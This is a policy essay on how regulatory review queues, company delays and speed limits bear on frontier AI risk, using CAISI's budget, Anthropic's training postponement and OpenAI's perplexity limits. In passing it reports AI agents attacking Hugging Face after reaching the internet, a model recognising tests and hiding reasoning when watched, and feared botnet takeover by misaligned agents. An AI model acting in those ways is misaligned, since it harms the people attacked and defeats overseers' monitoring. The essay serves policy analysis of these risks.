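An agency can have a short official review time and still make companies wait for months. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and each one occupies a review team for 30 days, for a total of 900 team-days. Two teams working every day supply only 730, so the backlog grows by 170 team-days, or nearly six models, each year. After one year, a new model would wait about 85 days before anyone started to test it.

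Three teams supply 1,095 team-days a year, so they would be busy about 82 percent of the time. Models don't arrive at even intervals, and if they arrive at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 20 days before the review begins. A fourth team would cut the wait to about three days. To make decisions quickly, an agency therefore needs reviewers who are sometimes idle, which can be hard to defend when legislators are looking for savings.

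CAISI has far less spare capacity. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, reports that the British body, the AI Security Institute, received £240 million in 2025 and has about £66 million a year to spend. If an experienced tester costs $500,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's budget pays for 20 people, or about three teams, with nothing left for computing power. The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 in computing credits, equal to 4 percent of CAISI's annual budget.

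CAISI has had leadership turnover as well as money problems. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now filling in. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A shorter chain of command could speed up decisions, but critics told the Associated Press that it could also let politics influence the agency's findings.

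How long a test takes depends on what the reviewers want to find out. CAISI ran further tests on GPT-5.6 during a limited preview that lasted 13 days. METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took four people 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The 30 days that several proposals allow may be plenty of time to test known hacking skills but too little to study a new kind of risk.

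Reviews may also get longer as models improve. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. They now need to examine every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right result. If an agent works for 16 hours, testers have many steps to examine.

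### What happens when the deadline passes

A law can set a deadline for an agency's review and the consequence of missing it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the agency missed the deadline. In the example with 30 models, suppose the deadline is 30 days after submission and a proper review takes all 30 days. Any model that has to wait for a review team could then be released without a proper review. If the law instead forbids release until the review is finished, every model gets a proper review, but the queue may grow.

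| Review teams | Unreviewed releases under automatic approval | Waiting time under automatic refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 14 of 30 | Grows by about 85 days each year |
| 3 | About 8 of 30 | About 20 days on average |
| 4 | About 4 of 30 | About 3 days on average |

Three teams have enough capacity to review every model over the year, but more than a quarter of the models would escape review because they arrived at a busy time. A company trying to avoid review could also wait until its rivals had submitted their models. With only two teams, automatic approval would let about half the models through without review, while automatic refusal would gradually become a ban on new models, even though no legislator had voted for one.

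A longer deadline would help under automatic approval, since a model could wait a few weeks and still get its full review. The agency could also review the most capable models first, so that any it failed to review would be the least worrying. But neither change would be enough for an agency with two review teams and enough work for two and a half.

### Ways to shorten the lag

Passing another law is the slowest way to update a rule. Winter and Bullock use the $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, as an example. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, R1, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so it understates the full development cost, but legislators would still have had to revisit the threshold much sooner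 than they expected.

An agency can usually revise a definition faster than a legislature can, but an American agency still has to publish a proposed change, consider comments and give reasons. Khan defends this process because it makes the agency harder for the industry to capture and lets companies plan. The length of task that models can handle would grow nearly fivefold during a nine-month process if it kept doubling every four months. Giving an agency this power also lets unelected officials make decisions of great economic importance. Winter and Bullock accept this drawback, but would limit the agency's authority and keep it answerable to Congress and the White House.

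Flexibility in one part of a law may not help if another part is fixed. The EU's AI Office has considerable freedom to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, but the AI Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has created a new one with its own legal duties, and the office cannot solve this by changing a threshold.

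Legislators can also write a rule in advance that applies only when something specific happens. For example, a law could require a developer to keep a model off the internet once an agreed test showed that the model could complete a serious cyberattack on its own. The delay would then be the time it took to notice the result, perhaps a few days. But this requires a good test, and nobody yet has one for loss of control or self-improvement. A company that ran the test itself would also have a reason to find its model just below the limit.

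Reviewers could save time by starting during training. If they did 20 days of a 30-day review on earlier copies of the model, the company would wait only 10 days after finishing it. The agency would not save any work, though, and might have to repeat tests if the last stage of training changed the model's behaviour. Continuous access would save more time, since evaluators who already know a company's systems don't have to learn them again for each model. But placing six government evaluators at each of five companies would cost $15 million a year at the rate assumed earlier, which is more than CAISI's whole budget. Evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may also become too sympathetic to it.

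AI could help the reviewers too. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, and METR already uses AI to read transcripts. If review tools improved as fast as the models under review, the lag might not grow. However, METR found that no AI-designed evaluation was useful, which suggests that people will still have to decide what to test, and few people can do this well.

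### Preparing powers in advance

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They argue that nobody can predict which risks advanced AI will create, but that a powerful technology with military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing suitable legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late.

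They would start with public disclosure and confidential reports to the government, then add independent audits. They would also protect employees who report dangers. California's law gives extra protection only to people whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, not to an engineer who happens to notice one. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who told the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Such protection could shorten the lag considerably, because a government often learns about a problem long after the first employee does.

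Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparation. They argue that the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing could be worth its cost. This is persuasive for CAISI's $10 million budget, which is tiny compared with what the companies spend, but less so for near-unlimited spending. Experienced testers are harder to find than money, and those an agency hires may have been doing useful safety work elsewhere.

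The strategy also separates having a power from using it, and the decision to use it adds its own delay. A president could leave a well-prepared power unused for political reasons, or use it against a company he disliked. Precise triggers and court review would reduce both dangers, but they would also reduce the flexibility that was the reason for preparing the power.

People who think the danger is already serious will find the plan too slow. Winter and Bullock reply that preparation is worthwhile even for those who want a ban, because preparation is more likely than a ban to become law soon. That is probably right, but preparation also needs support from someone in government. Their essay came out in April 2026, and by November the US testing agency had lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports.

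### The lag inside companies

Opponents of pre-approval often argue that internal safeguards avoid these delays because developers can change them immediately. This is true of some repairs. For example, Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a fault that had left its helper agents unmonitored, and no agency could write a rule that quickly.

But a company can't repair a fault that it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were missing from some of its traffic for eleven months. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows almost sevenfold in that time. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. At OpenAI, 55 days passed between the first signs that agents were reaching the internet and the discovery that they had attacked Hugging Face. All three delays were longer than 30 days, which OpenAI and others consider the upper limit for a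 government review.

Companies can be slow to write rules as well. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and published its guidelines for making safety cases during training 17 months later, in September 2026. That is about as long as the rulemaking in the earlier calculation, although the company changed many of its practices in between. Its staff also spent 77 percent more time on safety and alignment in September than in January, and OpenAI says this growth sped up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face attack.

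The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because governments noticed these problems even later, if at all. Companies still decide cases much faster than governments, and OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Their longest delays come before that decision, while a fault goes unnoticed or staff treat a warning as routine. A deadline set from outside the company for investigating and reporting warnings could shorten those delays without making companies wait for permission.

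## Whether delay reduces harm

A delay can be worth its cost if people use the time to make a disaster less likely or less damaging. Otherwise the delay only postpones the risk. Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. Postponing that harm by three months, with nothing else changed, is worth about $120 million at an interest rate of 5 percent a year. Almost all the value of a delay must therefore come from the work people do during it.

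### What has to happen in the meantime

The most ambitious use of a delay is alignment research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) explains that he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time, including more careful operations, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

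Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He suggested that companies meanwhile adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them. If he is right, a delay of a year or two could allow several rounds of revision, though it would not solve alignment. Those revisions would still be useful, because preventing some of the failures of 2026, such as an open internet connection and a badly handled alarm, required better engineering and management more than a scientific breakthrough.

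Repairing software is a more predictable use of a delay. If defenders get a flaw-finding model before attackers do, they can write repairs and, more slowly, persuade everyone to install them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has addressed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, though that number doesn't show how serious they were. A hospital with old software and few technical staff might need much longer than Anthropic to repair its systems. It also needs access to the model or to someone who has it.

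Better monitors may take longer to develop than anyone plans. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A few more weeks might not have changed the testers' answer, because they needed a better method as well as more time.

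Institutions can also use a delay to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. But a government can easily waste that time. An extra year would not have helped CAISI much without money and stable leadership.

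### Delaying release and delaying training

Holding back a release keeps a model away from criminals, but also from most defenders and ordinary users. If training continues, the gap widens between what the company has and what everyone else can use. For example, if a company finishes a better model every two months and holds each one back for four, the public is always two models behind. A thief who stole the newest weights could attack people whose defensive tools were four months old. Giving the model to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos, narrows this gap only for them.

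Delaying a release also weakens the company's competitive position. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic still had the model during those months, so the delay did not slow the technology itself.

A company that delays training slows its own training, but not necessarily that of other companies. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and was not responding to a particular incident. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports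 that dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and related work, with over 100 more to follow. Smaller research projects continue, so the finished model may arrive less than six weeks late.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. TechTrenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic had told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month. A false statement in the filing would have carried legal risk, so the delay is probably genuine. Embedded evaluators could confirm when the next run starts.

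Anthropic's delay does not slow other developers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic is delaying training and, according to the same article, has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

### From an option to slow down to a speed limit

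Employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on 28 July. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, but said that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026). The letter was easy to support because it asked for a way to slow development without saying when to use it. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

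In his September essay, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to accept embedded evaluators. He also wanted democratic countries to coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

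In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Mynavi News reports that authorities could stop any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. The proposal is considerably stronger than Anthropic's October draft, which let the government act only through a judge and only against an imminent threat.

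The newest idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that finished a model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

A fixed wait slows progress more when development is faster. Suppose a company takes six months to build each generation of models and uses the previous generation to build it. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to nine months, which slows progress by a third. If automation cut the building time to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four months, and the company could build three generations a year instead of twelve. With a 14-day wait, it could still build about eight.

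The company could weaken the limit by using older models during the wait, by improving its models in steps too small to trigger the limit, or by describing capability research as safety research. TechTrenches criticises Anthropic's own version because the company decides for itself which research counts as safety research. Under a law, an outside agency would have to decide, which would be difficult because better methods of finding a model's faults can also help a developer improve the model.

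OpenAI would tie delay to results instead of dates. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

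Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* turned this into a proposal for shared thresholds that no developer could pass without adequate safeguards, beginning with monitorability. OpenAI also wants evolving limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, because people might not understand even a perfectly aligned system well enough to control it. It has published its own perplexity figures over time so that others can compare their progress.

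Perplexity is useful for measuring pre-training but doubtful as a measure of danger, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies would also need to use the same test documents, which no model had seen in training. OpenAI accepts that other evaluations are necessary. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave no date for a first limit.

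A waiting period is easy to enforce, but it can expire before anyone has learned anything. Delaying release until a milestone is met avoids that problem, but companies might declare it met too easily, or research might fail to reach it for years. Amodei's plan includes both, since his fifth principle would let authorities block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Using both seems better than using either alone, if someone other than the developer judges the safeguards.

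### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a new model would give people $12 billion a year more in benefits than existing models do. A three-month review would then cost $3 billion, assuming the model's successor arrives on the same date either way. If the review halves a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion harm, it averts $0.5 billion of expected harm, much less than it costs. If the harm were $1 trillion, the same review would avert $5 billion of expected harm and be worth doing.

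Let p be the chance of the harm, H its size, r the fraction by which the review reduces p, and C the cost of the delay. The review is worthwhile if r × p × H is greater than C.

| Case | Expected harm averted | Gain after $3 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion harm, chance falls from 1% to 0.5% | $0.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| $100 billion harm, chance falls from 10% to 5% | $5 billion | $2 billion |
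| $600 billion harm, chance falls from 1% to 0.5% | $3 billion | None |
| $1 trillion harm, chance falls from 1% to 0.5% | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion harm, chance falls from 1% to 0.9% | $1 billion | −$2 billion |
| $1 trillion harm, but half the risk comes from developers outside the rule | $2.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

A shorter review is easier to justify. If 30 days were enough to halve the 1 percent chance of harm, the cost would fall to about $1 billion, and the review would be worthwhile for any harm above $200 billion. This is a reason to start reviews during training and to avoid long queues.

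Nobody knows p for a new kind of accident, and r may be even harder to estimate. The White House's 2026 reviews produced no published findings from which anyone could calculate how much they had reduced the risk. The cost of delay is easier to estimate, at least for the company, which can forecast its lost sales. But the benefits users would miss are uncertain, especially if the model would have helped with medical research.

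The two sides disagree most about how large and how likely the harm is. If Amodei's botnet would do $300 billion in damage, a three-month review that halved the chance of it would pay for itself only if that chance was above 2 percent before the review. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. If that is even roughly right, the few billion dollars a review would cost hardly matter, and the only important question is whether a delay would reduce the danger.

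*AI as Normal Technology* expects AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and considers AI a tool that people can keep under control. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and recommends making society more resilient. Defences such as fixing software flaws would be useful in either case, and people can work on them without stopping any training run.

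In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz traces much of the dispute to different expectations about how fast AI will progress. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development by 2027 will think the coming months are unusually valuable, while someone who expects slow change will think society has time to adapt anyway.

### Rivals and open models

A company that slows down alone may only fall behind its competitors, so each may keep going even if all would prefer a general slowdown. This is known as a prisoner's dilemma. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework makes the problem explicit by allowing the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

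Open models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how long the leading developers can usefully delay on their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best models. If the leading developers stopped and open developers kept their pace, the public would have models as good as the leaders' after about four months, probably with weaker safeguards. A delay of a year or two would need to include the open developers.

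The lead over China may be somewhat longer than the lead over open models. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which include some of the best open ones. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a third of the lead over open models by Epoch's figure, and probably at least an eighth of the lead over China by Amodei's. If the lead over China is six months or less, the delay would use up a quarter or more of it. Mowshowitz thinks China is further behind than Amodei does, particularly in its ability to advance the frontier on its own.

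Developers who are behind might also slow down if the leaders did. Some of them train on the answers of more advanced models, so they would have less to copy if those models stopped improving. Amodei wants stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against theft and a crackdown on such copying when it is unauthorised. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open models. The measures Amodei wants could make the lead last longer, but a developer with enough chips and good researchers could still catch up without copying.

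A voluntary agreement among the American companies might be illegal, because competition law restricts deals in which rivals agree to limit what they produce. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*, and Congress is considering clearer protection for companies that cooperate on safety. A law that applied to every frontier developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

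### Stored computing power

Companies can keep buying chips while training is paused. Suppose a company doubles its computing power every six months and normally trains a larger model each time. If a law stops training for a year, the company's next run could use four times as much computing power as its last. The company would have skipped the model in between, in which testers might have seen warning signs.

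This objection is serious for a complete pause with a fixed end, but a government could lift the limit gradually. In the example, it could let the company double the size of its training runs, examine the result, and then let it double them again. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) similarly suggested an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year. Progress depends on experiments as well as chips, so a company that could not run large experiments during the pause would have learned less by the time it ended.

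### Who loses and who gains

A slowdown could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a future model would save 100,000 lives a year, reaching it one year later would mean 100,000 more deaths. 80,000 Hours replies that people could go on using today's models, whose benefits they have barely begun to explore. This is a good answer for office work and much scientific research, but today's models would not help a patient whose cure depends on the next one.

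Critics also suspect the leading companies of protecting themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's rules would let the incumbents write the regulations and keep others out, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the November essay, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay appeared. The rise doesn't prove much, because funds tracking a major stock index also had to buy the shares that day.

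How much the leaders would gain depends on how the rule is designed. A shared capability limit would affect them first and give their rivals time to catch up. Mandatory audits are more likely to protect the leaders, because the cost burdens newcomers most. A wait of 60 to 90 days could help or hurt the leader, since it would take away some of its advantage but also slow any rival close enough to overtake it.

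Others think the proposals would not protect the public enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Casar responded to the November essay by repeating his call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. The question is fair because Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply if China stopped too.

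### Washington and Beijing

The US government has refused to slow down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reported later that month that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The Democratic Congress that takes office in January may be more sympathetic, but Trump could veto any law it passed.

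Beijing also reacted badly. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The charge had some basis, since Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting its access to chips. Chinese officials might reasonably ask what they would get in return for cooperating.

The two governments have nevertheless started talking. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. The channel does not limit what either country can train, but it could help if, for example, an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese network, and Beijing needed to know quickly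 that the attack was an accident.

A mutual slowdown would need a way to detect secret training, such as inspections of large data centres or the chip checks that Belfield described. Otherwise, each government would have to trust the other not to take advantage of the delay. These methods could take years to develop, but the two countries could start before either agreed to slow down. The employees' letter asked for roughly this kind of early work, so its request is more practical than it may first appear.
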